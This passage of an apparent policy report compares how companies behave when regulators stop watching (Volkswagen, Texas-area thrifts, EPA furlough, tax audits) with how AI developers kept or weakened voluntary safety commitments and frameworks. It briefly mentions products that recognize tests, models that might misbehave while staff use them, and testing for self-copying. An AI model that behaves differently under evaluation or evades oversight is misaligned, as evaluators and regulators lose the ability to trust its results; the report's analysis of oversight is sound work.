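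Official tests missed Volkswagen's excess diesel emissions for years. Researchers at West Virginia University, who weren't looking for cheating, found them by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. The company blamed technical faults for more than a year, and admitted cheating only after regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. In 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties.

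Companies sometimes only appear to improve when they are watched, but that doesn't explain most of the improvements in banking or Gujarat, which also showed up in independent measures. How much a company can fake depends on how it is monitored.

### What makes monitoring credible

A company has little reason to fear an observer whose findings have no consequences. This may be why the paper mills ignored formal notices but reacted to fines. Banks do respond to private warnings, but a bank that ignores one can face a public order, a fine, or limits on its growth and dividends. In each of these cases the watchers, or the agency they reported to, could enforce a binding rule. Where no rule exists, the consequences have to be of another kind, such as bad publicity, lost customers or a stricter law.

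Penalties don't always have to be large to have an effect. The median fine in Evans and colleagues' data was only $11,500, and the operators of other plants still noticed. But Volkswagen had much to gain from selling cars that couldn't pass an honest test, so a fine of that size wouldn't have deterred it.

Who chooses and pays the watcher also matters. In Gujarat, the auditors had to please the plants they audited to get hired again. Companies can sometimes choose their regulator too. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, changed its legal status in 2006 so that the lenient thrift supervisor would oversee it, and two years later it had to sell itself to avoid failing. Independent evaluators inside AI companies need the developers' permission to get access, so they face a version of this problem even if they are scrupulous. Paying them from a common fund would solve only part of it, because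 a developer could still refuse to let them in.

If a company can't predict when it will be inspected, it can't clean up just for that day. A regulator can still concentrate on the companies that worry it most, as long as it arrives unannounced. It doesn't need to choose them by lottery, which worked badly in Gujarat. Constant measurement also works, because it leaves no unmonitored time to exploit. If a product can recognize a test, the test's content has to be unpredictable too. A surprise visit to Volkswagen's laboratory would have caught nothing if the inspectors had run the standard test, which the cars could recognize.

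Measuring the harm itself is the hardest condition to meet. Volkswagen's regulators wanted to limit street-level air pollution, but they tested exhaust in a laboratory.

Large banks fail so rarely that Hirtle and colleagues couldn't use failures to judge supervision. They had to rely on warning signs such as bad loans and volatile earnings, but could check those signs against share prices, which a bank can't easily manipulate. A catastrophe caused by an AI model might happen once or never, so evaluators also have to rely on warning signs, such as whether a model helps with a cyberattack in a test. They have no equivalent of share prices for checking whether a model that passes is safer.

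## How quickly does restraint fade when attention moves on?

Restraint can weaken because the threat becomes less likely, because the watchers leave, or because the gain from defying them grows. A factory that hauls its waste away only for fear of a fine may start dumping it if the regulator announces a lenient year, if the local inspector retires, or if hauling becomes more expensive while the inspector is still at work. Hiring a new inspector would restore the factory's earlier incentive to haul after a retirement, but not after a rise in the cost of hauling.

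Researchers know much more about what happens when monitoring ends than about what happens when the threat of a law fades. This is partly because in the clearest case of such a threat, the threat to cap credit card rates, rates stayed low after the threat ended.

### Two supervisors for 500 savings banks

In September 1983 the office that supervised savings banks, or thrifts, in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Most of the 11 who remained were clerical staff, and only two were supervisory agents, who divided nearly 500 thrifts between them. A few years later, the normal maximum was three thrifts per supervisor.

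*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) uses the move to study how thrifts behave when supervisors leave but the rules stay the same. It covers federally chartered thrifts, which faced the same capital requirements and lending limits across the country. The move had nothing to do with the thrifts' condition. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, Arkansas's members of Congress had blocked the move for decades, and the official argument for Dallas was mainly that it was easier to reach.

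Supervision took years to recover. The office had to train new people, and at the end of 1983 the federal government ordered staff cuts. In fiscal year 1984, 43% of the district's examiners were trainees, about twice the national share. The number of examinations didn't return to its earlier level until 1986.

Kandrac and Schlusche tracked three kinds of risky real estate holdings: loans on commercial property, loans for buying and developing land, and stakes in subsidiaries called service corporations. At the end of 1982 these made up 9.8% of assets at thrifts in the district and 7.3% elsewhere. The two groups' holdings moved in parallel until the office left Little Rock, then rose sharply in the district and stayed nearly flat elsewhere.

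Kandrac and Schlusche repeated the comparison with several groups of thrifts from outside the district. The figures are the extra increase in risky holdings up to mid-1985, in percentage points of assets:

| Comparison | Without controls | With all controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| District against all other districts | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| District against the neighboring Atlanta district | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| District against 167 matched thrifts elsewhere | 5.1 | 3.3 |
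| Arkansas against Missouri | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| District against five other oil states | 3.0 | 2.9 |

The controls account for local economic conditions and each thrift's finances. The Atlanta district had many thrifts with similar balance sheets. For the matched group, Kandrac and Schlusche paired each thrift in the district with one elsewhere that was similar in age, size, capital and loan types.

They added the last two comparisons because high oil prices had fed a property boom in Texas, so thrifts there might have made more property loans because more people wanted to borrow. But Arkansas produced little oil, and its thrifts still took on much more risk than those in neighboring Missouri, which belonged to another district. The gap also remained when the comparison group came from other oil states, though with all controls it was significant only at the 10% level. Texas thrifts also increased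 their risky holdings no more than thrifts in the rest of the district.

Kandrac and Schlusche ran a placebo test, which checks a group that the supposed cause shouldn't affect. They used commercial banks, which could make the same kinds of loans in the same towns but answered to other supervisors. They matched each thrift with the two most similar commercial banks in its district and found no significant increase in risky holdings at the banks in the five states. A local property boom should have led these banks to take more risk too.

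Nearly insolvent thrifts had another reason to gamble, because the government's insurance fund would cover their depositors' losses. But well-capitalized thrifts increased their risky holdings about as much as weak ones did.

By the end of 1985, the extra holdings had passed 7% of assets. Early in 1986 the national board borrowed 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks. They carried out more than three times as many examinations as the district had in all of 1985, according to Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020). The extra risk-taking then stopped.

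The evidence that risk-taking rose when supervisors left is stronger than the evidence that it stopped because examiners arrived. Oil prices collapsed in the same months of 1986, which would have discouraged property lending in Texas anyway, and the comparison ends in June of that year.

Thrifts could immediately stop making risky loans, but they couldn't easily get rid of the ones they had already made. By the mid-1980s the average American thrift had capital of about 3.5% of its assets, and less than 1% by a stricter measure. If a thrift with capital of 1% had put an extra 5% of its assets into these loans, losing a fifth of that money would have wiped out its capital. In other districts, thrifts with more of these holdings were more likely to fail.

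Between 1983 and 1990, thrift failures in the five states also cost the insurance fund more than comparable failures elsewhere, by about 30 percentage points of the failed thrift's assets. Commercial bank failures in the same states were not unusually costly. Delay was part of the reason. Thrifts that failed in the five states were about three times as likely as those elsewhere to have been below the 3% capital minimum a year earlier. The shortage of supervisors had let insolvent thrifts stay open and healthy ones take more risk. Bank Director reports that a later version of the paper put the damage at about 24 extra failures and $5.4 billion. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), adds that the thrifts grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital.

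### Mergers that nobody had to report

A higher reporting threshold that took effect in 2001 cut merger notices to American antitrust agencies by 70%. The agencies kept their staff, and smaller mergers that harmed competition were still illegal, but the agencies now had to find out about those mergers some other way.

The rise in mergers between competitors that followed was limited to the newly exempt deals. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, found no such rise, relative to other mergers, among larger deals that companies still had to report, which makes a general wave of mergers between competitors a less likely explanation.

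A company that kept its deal just below the threshold avoided a real risk of investigation. In 2020 the agencies investigated about 8.4% of the mergers that were less than $50 million above the threshold, according to *Stealth Mergers* (2024).

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the change led to more mergers but says Wollmann hasn't shown that they did harm. Two companies can share an industry code without competing, and some small deals may have gone ahead because they no longer involved the cost and uncertainty of a filing. Companies that didn't compete were also spared the paperwork, so its cost can't easily explain why competitors in particular merged more. But fear of a mistaken investigation may have deterred competitors from harmless mergers, so some of the lost restraint may not have been worth having.

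Wollmann later found evidence that kidney dialysis mergers exempt from reporting almost completely escaped enforcement and lowered the quality of care, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*.

Companies also became more secretive. Law firms had warned clients that announcing an exempt deal could bring it to the agencies' attention. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* found that by 2011, mergers with undisclosed prices had risen by nearly 50% relative to those with published prices. Among deals with undisclosed prices, mergers between competitors also grew faster than others after 2001. Secrecy makes fading restraint hard to measure, because companies that stop restraining themselves may also stop publishing the information that would show it.

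Mergers are also hard to undo. Stapp cites a gas company that bought its only potential rival, and the government then spent 17 years in litigation challenging the deal. A short lapse in scrutiny can therefore do lasting damage. The same could happen if an AI developer published a dangerous model for anyone to download while nobody was checking.

### Inspectors sent home

Pollution data can show much faster responses, because satellites and sensors record pollution daily. During the government shutdown of 2018–19, the EPA sent nearly all its pollution inspectors home for about a month. *Coal plants emitted more pollution during the last government shutdown* (Zhang, Li and Khanna, 2025) used satellite data to measure particles in the air within 3 kilometers of about 200 coal-fired power plants. Because the furlough left no unaffected plants for comparison, the researchers compared particle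 levels near each plant with levels there on the same dates in the previous five years.

Particle levels were 15 to 20% higher during the furlough and returned to normal when the inspectors came back. The plants' own emissions may have risen by a larger percentage, because the air around a plant also contains particles from other sources.

An unusual winter could distort this comparison, but that is less likely because sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides did not increase. Sensors inside the smokestacks measure both gases continuously, even during a shutdown, while enforcement of the particle limits depends on visits and samples collected by hand. The researchers also found that the weather, the amount of electricity generated, the choice of boilers and the type of coal did not explain the increase in particles. They concluded that operators had turned down the devices that remove particles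 from smoke, which cost money to run because they use electricity.

The EPA kept its inspectors in 2020, but on 26 March it said it did not expect to penalize companies for missing routine monitoring, testing or reporting if it agreed that the pandemic was the cause. Critics objected that the policy initially had no clear end date. It expired on 31 August (Wilner, 2020, *EPA's relaxed enforcement of pollution reporting due to COVID-19 ends in August*).

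Persico and Johnson (2020), in *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, compared counties that had at least six industrial sites reporting toxic releases with counties that had fewer. In the month after the announcement, fine-particle pollution in the more industrial counties rose by 0.82 micrograms per cubic meter relative to the others. The paper gives this increase as 9% in one passage and 12% in others. The comparison controls for stay-at-home orders and, using phone location data, for reduced travel.

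This is weaker evidence than the furlough study. The pandemic was changing traffic, factory output and staffing in the same weeks, and a plant whose technicians were ill might have polluted more even without a change in policy. Many states also announced similar leniency, according to *Enforcement Discretion Policies in the United States* (Evans, Grant and colleagues, 2022), so the EPA may not be responsible for all of the increase. A small comparison of California counties, *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability*, found suggestive evidence of an effect for the oil industry but not enough evidence for manufacturing. Persico and Johnson's data end on 25 April 2020, so they can't show whether pollution fell again when the policy expired.

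### After a tax audit

*Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2015) found in US tax records that companies became gradually more aggressive about reducing their taxes for a few years after an audit, and then sharply less aggressive.

When DeBacker and colleagues compared each company with itself before and after an audit, they found lower tax rates after the audit. Comparing different companies suggests the opposite, because large companies both pay higher tax rates and get more audits. *The Impact of Legal Enforcement* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2012), an early draft, placed the lowest rates about five years after the audit closed.

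They attribute the pattern to how companies estimate their risk of being audited. Just after an audit, a company may worry that the tax agency sees it as a likely cheat. Each year without another audit makes that seem less likely, so the company takes more chances. Eventually another audit seems due, and the company becomes careful again. An audit can also teach a company that the penalties are milder than it had feared, which would make it bolder right away.

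Choi and Kim, by contrast, estimated that tax avoidance fell by 4.23% after an audit and stayed lower for at least three years. They used generative AI to find mentions of audits in companies' public disclosures. The reduction was greatest during the audit and the year after it, and then shrank, according to Bayes Business School's *Tax audits cast a lingering chill over targeted firms, study suggests*.

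DeBacker and colleagues compared companies' tax rates with those from before the audit closed, when some companies may already have been more careful than usual. Choi and Kim used a baseline from before the audit opened. Choi and Kim also studied only audits that companies disclosed, whereas DeBacker and colleagues had the tax agency's own records. These differences may not explain the whole disagreement, so it is unclear whether an audit makes a typical company more careful or less.

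Companies may also show less restraint when they expect fewer auditors. Hannah Smith Antinozzi and coauthors studied 10,992 companies from 2011 to 2021 and found that companies took more aggressive tax positions when the IRS's forecast budget was cut, according to PR Newswire's *Companies Take More Aggressive Tax Positions When IRS Budgets Get Cut*.

### When defiance becomes more profitable

Restraint can also fade because breaking a rule becomes more rewarding, even if the threat and the scrutiny stay the same. Few studies isolate this cause, because other conditions usually change at the same time. For example, Congress gave the thrifts wider powers to make risky property loans in 1980 and 1982, shortly before the supervisors quit. Thrifts elsewhere had the same new powers and used them much less, so the powers alone can't explain what happened. But the loss of supervisors might have mattered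 less in 1975, when thrifts had fewer risky investments to choose from.

An approaching rule can temporarily make pollution more profitable. If a strict standard will soon make an old power plant worthless, its owner has a reason to run it hard until then. McKinley (2025) estimated that this incentive raised annual carbon dioxide emissions and air pollution by 6.5%, using a change in the legal procedure for introducing US power plant rules. An AI developer might similarly hurry to release a model before a law takes effect. Competition can also raise the cost of restraint without any change in the law, which may be one reason some AI developers have weakened their safety policies.

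### How fast restraint faded

| What changed | Data | When conduct changed | What happened later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPA inspectors sent home, 2018–19 | Daily | During the month-long furlough | Back to normal when inspectors returned |
| EPA leniency, 2020 | Daily | Within a month | Unknown |
| Thrift supervisors quit, 1983 | Quarterly or half-yearly | Within nine months, growing for two years | Increase stopped in 1986 |
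| Small mergers exempt, 2001 | Yearly | Over the following years | Exemption remained |
| Tax audit closed (DeBacker and colleagues) | Yearly | From the first year, worsening for about five | More careful again |
| Tax audit (Choi and Kim) | Yearly | Restraint shrank after the first year | Some left in year three |
| Credit card threat ended, 1992 | Yearly | No clear change | Rates stayed low |

Some of these differences come from the data, since yearly figures can't show that a response took only a week. But the order also makes sense, because a plant operator can turn down a filter in minutes, while a thrift has to find borrowers and a merger takes months to negotiate.

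None of these studies allows a reliable estimate of a half-life, the time it takes for half of the restraint to disappear. To estimate one, we would have to know how companies would eventually behave with no restraint. If the thrifts' extra risky holdings would have leveled off at 8% of assets, they were well past halfway when the examiners arrived, but if they would have leveled off at 20%, they weren't yet halfway. For the coal plants, the main estimate is an average over the whole furlough, so it doesn't show whether the response took one day or ten. There is no decay to measure where credit card rates never rebounded.

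### What makes restraint last

Equipment can outlast the pressure that led a company to buy it, but only if it is cheap to keep using. The cleaner power plants that utilities built in the 1960s, studied by Clay and colleagues, meet this condition because a tall smokestack costs almost nothing to leave standing. The coal plant operators in the furlough study had also paid for their filters long before, but the filters still cost money to run, and operators apparently cut that spending as soon as they could. An AI developer that has rebuilt its test environments to contain its agents would gain little by undoing the work, but it has to pay for careful safety testing again with every model.

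There is less evidence that new managers and procedures make restraint last. Among the thrifts that moved to a stricter supervisor in 2011, those that had also changed their management changed their lending most, and the plants in Gujarat were still cleaner six months after their last audit. But in both cases the regulator was still in place. In the five states that lost their supervisors in 1983, decades of supervision had not created habits that lasted a year. Staff at the agency matter too, because the thrifts responded within months to the loss of experienced supervisors, and replacing them took the agency more than two years.

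There is stronger evidence that independent records help restraint last. During the furlough, emissions rose only for pollutants that no smokestack sensor was measuring. Tax audits of individuals show a similar pattern. The US tax agency chose people at random for audits from 2006 to 2009, so the results aren't skewed by auditors' usual focus on suspicious cases. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2018) found that these people paid substantially more tax in the following years, but that the effect was short-lived when no third party, such as an employer, reported their income. The incident reports that New York will require from AI developers are a weaker safeguard than independent records because the developers write the reports themselves.

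A binding rule can also take effect before attention fades, but someone has to check compliance. The thrifts had the same rules before and after their supervisors quit, and competitors merged more after 2001 even though the law on harmful mergers hadn't changed.

Early notice of a rule seems to help most when companies haven't yet made the investments it will affect. In the 1960s, utilities that expected stricter limits were still designing their new plants, so an early signal led them to build cleaner ones. The owners in McKinley's study already had old plants that the coming rule would make worthless, and advance notice gave them a reason to pollute more.

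## Have AI developers kept their promises to governments?

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. No AI-specific law required these public promises at the time, and breaking one carried no set penalty. If a company kept one, it may have done so to protect its reputation, to make a law less likely, or because it had planned to do the same thing anyway.

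### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Eight more companies followed in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, a practice known as red-teaming
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
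- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who steals them can run it
- reward outsiders who report security flaws
- help people recognize AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what their models can and can't do
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- use AI to help with society's greatest challenges

The promises applied only to new models more powerful than existing ones. The White House set up no way to check on them, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

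The companies said they would keep the promises until regulations covered the same issues, which in 2023 seemed likely to happen soon. The White House was preparing an executive order on AI, senators were discussing licenses for the most powerful models, and the European Parliament had just adopted its version of the AI Act. President Biden signed the order that October, requiring developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety test results.

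A second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came out of a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now known as Z.ai), and four more (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) joined later. Legislation was closer by then. EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act on the day the summit opened. That same week, California's Senate passed SB 1047, a bill to require safety plans for the most expensive models. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September.

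*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) required the companies that signed it to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't stay below those thresholds.

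That promise is much stronger than anything on the White House list. But each company chose its own thresholds, so it could make the promise easy to keep by setting them high. The text also let companies change their approach as the science developed, as long as they publicly explained why, so a company that weakens its framework hasn't necessarily broken the promise.

### How well did companies meet the White House commitments?

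Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. They scored all 16 signers on each one, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. A company earned a point if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each of the 480 items separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

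| Company | Score |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Inflection | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |
| Average of all 16 | 52% |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, according to the published abstract by Wang and colleagues. Some of the 11 barely train models of their own and have few weights to protect. Others may have good security but not want to disclose details that could help thieves.

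The companies did better where publicity helps them sell a product, and all 16 reported what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could point to an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92%, was for labeling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies had nothing to label because their models produced neither.

The first group to sign scored 69% on average and the second group 45%. The first group's two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fit the early signers' businesses better. All of the early signers except Inflection also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that has published guidance on putting such commitments into practice. These six companies averaged 74%. It's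 therefore impossible to say how much of the gap comes from signing early, being a frontier developer or belonging to the association.

These scores measure disclosure, which can differ a lot from conduct. Companies promised to publish information only in the commitment on public reporting, so a company that guarded its model weights well without disclosing it would score zero for protecting them. The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

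A more serious problem is that the study scored only companies that signed, and scored them only once, which makes it hard to tell whether the promises changed anything. Some of the promised work had begun before anyone promised it. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts probe GPT-4 for weaknesses before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it signed. King and Lenox could show that the chemical industry's Responsible Care program achieved little only because they also had data on companies that hadn't joined. Researchers could likewise score xAI and Mistral, which never signed the White House commitments, on the same 30 indicators. The comparison would be rough, since both companies were new in 2023.

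### Who published a safety framework after Seoul?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the summit began. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2025) counted twelve companies with frameworks.

The nine new frameworks are the best evidence that a promise to governments changed what companies did. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just as the deadline arrived. It's hard to see why they would have chosen the same ten days without the promise. Pressure from Washington had also just eased, since President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January.

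In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed the same twelve companies, with none added since the deadline. Six signers had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, count all eight as having failed to honor their commitment. Mistral and Zhipu still had no public framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). One of the other six may have published since METR's count.

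In Seoul, 20 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model they couldn't make safe. This was the strongest part of their pledge, and many of the published frameworks leave it out. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a model's release and eight set conditions for halting its development. By the end of 2025, only six of the 20 companies had published both kinds of conditions: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

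The most recent independent ratings come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its panel of outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026:

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Framework published | Grade for framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
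| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |

Two of the signers did no better than the two companies that never signed. By METR's count, none of the three Chinese signers had published a framework, and neither had Alibaba or DeepSeek, which didn't sign, so signing seems to have made no visible difference in China. Chinese companies may give more attention to their own government, which already requires safety assessments before many models can be released. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves, but it hasn't published the results.

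The reviewers criticized even the better frameworks for vague thresholds. A framework might require that a model not "significantly" help someone build a weapon, but not specify which test result would count as significant. They also found that few companies give anyone outside management the power to stop a release. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can overrule its internal safety advisory group.

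These grades depend on judgment. The panel used no fixed weights, and the institute couldn't verify what companies said about themselves. Small changes between editions mean little, because the panel gained a member and the 2026 edition added indicators on military use and safety incidents. Still, of the eight companies that also appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), only Meta had a higher overall score in 2026. The other seven scored lower, though the top three companies' scores barely changed.

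### What companies changed, and when

Companies have revised their frameworks many times, and the political situation has changed just as often:

| Period | Political pressure | What developers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2023 | Biden signs his executive order | Anthropic and OpenAI publish the first frameworks |
| May 2024 | AI Act approved; SB 1047 advances | Google publishes a framework; 16 companies sign in Seoul |
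| September–October 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Anthropic issues version 2.0 of its policy |
| January–February 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others publish frameworks; xAI publishes a draft |
| March–May 2025 | No federal replacement | Google's model card is late; OpenAI adds a clause about rivals; xAI misses its own deadline |
| July–September 2025 | EU code of practice published; SB 53 signed | xAI finishes its framework; Google adds new risks to its own |
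| January–April 2026 | SB 53 in force | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause; Google and Meta revise their frameworks |
| May 2026 | EU enforcement is two months away | OpenAI publishes a framework written for the new laws |

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It published a six-page card 22 days later and a fuller one at the end of April. Google explained the delay by saying that the March release was experimental, although members of the public could already use the model.

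That August, 60 British legislators signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers had examined the model. The Seoul commitments include public transparency but set no deadline for it, so Google could argue that it had complied. Under the White House list, companies were to report on every significant public release, also without a deadline. The Seoul commitments did set a deadline for safety frameworks, and a similar one for model cards would have made clear whether Google's was late.

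xAI published only a draft framework in February 2025, and the draft applied to future models rather than to the ones it was already selling. The company said it would finish the framework within three months, but it missed that deadline too. The final version is dated 20 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that nothing in it links a breached threshold to a decision about releasing a model, so xAI can exceed a threshold without having to change its plans.

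OpenAI rewrote its framework on 15 April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the company's aims as a sharper focus on the most important risks, stronger requirements for reducing them and clearer guidance for its staff. But the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must then acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and make sure the change doesn't increase the overall risk of severe harm, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

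In the rewrite, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe and do. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointing out that the first version's highest threshold had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to take action. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, praised the new version's clearer structure and its attention to models that might misbehave while OpenAI's staff are using them. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it doesn't say how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

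Anthropic made the biggest change to its commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do on its own from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Whether Anthropic will consider a pause now depends partly on its competitors.

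Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had hoped that clear thresholds would help people agree about the risks, but tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. Governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had turned toward competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards required for the most capable models, such as security against the best-equipped state hackers.

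The new policy is stricter in some respects. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and obtain outside reviews of some of them. The board must approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on a comparison with competitors. METR's policy director nevertheless worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and no single step seems large enough to justify stopping.

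Anthropic has also been revising the policy more often. Version 2.0 came 13 months after version 1.0, but the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions in the four and a half months after version 3.0. Frequent revisions can correct mistakes quickly, but they make it harder for outsiders to hold a company to what it said.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned commitments to pause. Meta, for instance, had said in its 2025 framework that it would stop development if a model posed a critical risk that the company couldn't reduce. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". However, OpenAI had added its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so the rewrite can't have started the trend.

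### What the new laws added

While companies loosened their voluntary policies, they also wrote separate documents for California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit both. Anthropic has a similar document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

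These documents make an unusually good comparison, because the same company wrote both a voluntary policy and a legal one at about the same time. The legal ones cover some things that the voluntary ones leave out:

| | Voluntary policy | Document written for the laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: manipulation | Dropped persuasion in 2025 | Includes harmful manipulation |
| OpenAI: contacting authorities | No written requirement to notify any outside body | Includes external reporting of incidents |
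| Anthropic: harm that counts | The most extreme risks, such as threats to humanity's existence | More than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion in damage |

OpenAI's policy counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. California's definition starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion. Companies that follow the EU's code have to address harmful manipulation, which resembles the risk that OpenAI had judged not severe enough to track. The rules probably caused these additions, since OpenAI had chosen otherwise when it was free to do so.

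Adding a risk to a document is much easier than reducing the risk. Anthropic's legal document describes the company's work on harmful manipulation as still exploratory, and the document mainly covers publicly released models.

The laws may also discourage ambitious promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that new laws increasingly treat safety frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable. Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes or face a penalty of up to $1 million. Since companies write their own frameworks, they can reduce their legal risk by promising less, which is an incentive they didn't have in 2023. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Its stated reasons don't suggest that the law prompted this, and it had already put its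 legal duties in a separate document.

A law can also make it harder to tell whether a company is keeping a promise voluntarily. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the highest threshold for cyberattack ability in its safety framework. It had reached this conclusion only the night before. The framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches that threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The quick announcement suggests that the framework still affected what the company did. But by then OpenAI was subject to SB 53, and the EU had gained its enforcement powers five days earlier, so the announcement is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done without either.

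### Why did companies weaken their promises?

If companies loosened their promises mainly because regulation had become less likely, they should have done so after January 2025 and tightened them again as new laws approached. The spring of 2025 fits this explanation. Google's late model card, OpenAI's clause about rivals and xAI's missed deadline all came within four months after Trump revoked Biden's AI order. Anthropic also named the political climate as one of its reasons.

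Other dates fit less well. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks within weeks of the revocation. In 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause while SB 53 was in force and the EU was preparing to enforce the AI Act. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place. That's fair for commitments to pause, which SB 53 doesn't require, but the California law already required published frameworks.

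The theory of regulatory threat can also explain weaker promises in 2026, because a company that can no longer prevent a law loses that reason to restrain itself. But if companies promise less both when the threat of a law fades and when a law becomes certain, we can't tell from the dates alone which one mattered.

Competition better explains which promises companies gave up. Publishing a test report does a developer little harm even if its rivals publish nothing, but a six-month pause could lose it many of its customers. The leading developers mostly kept or added to the promises that did them little harm, and loosened the one that could lose them customers. The new wording of that promise also refers directly to competitors. This resembles the earlier example in which lawmakers react to the least careful of four companies, so no company gains by being more careful than the rest.

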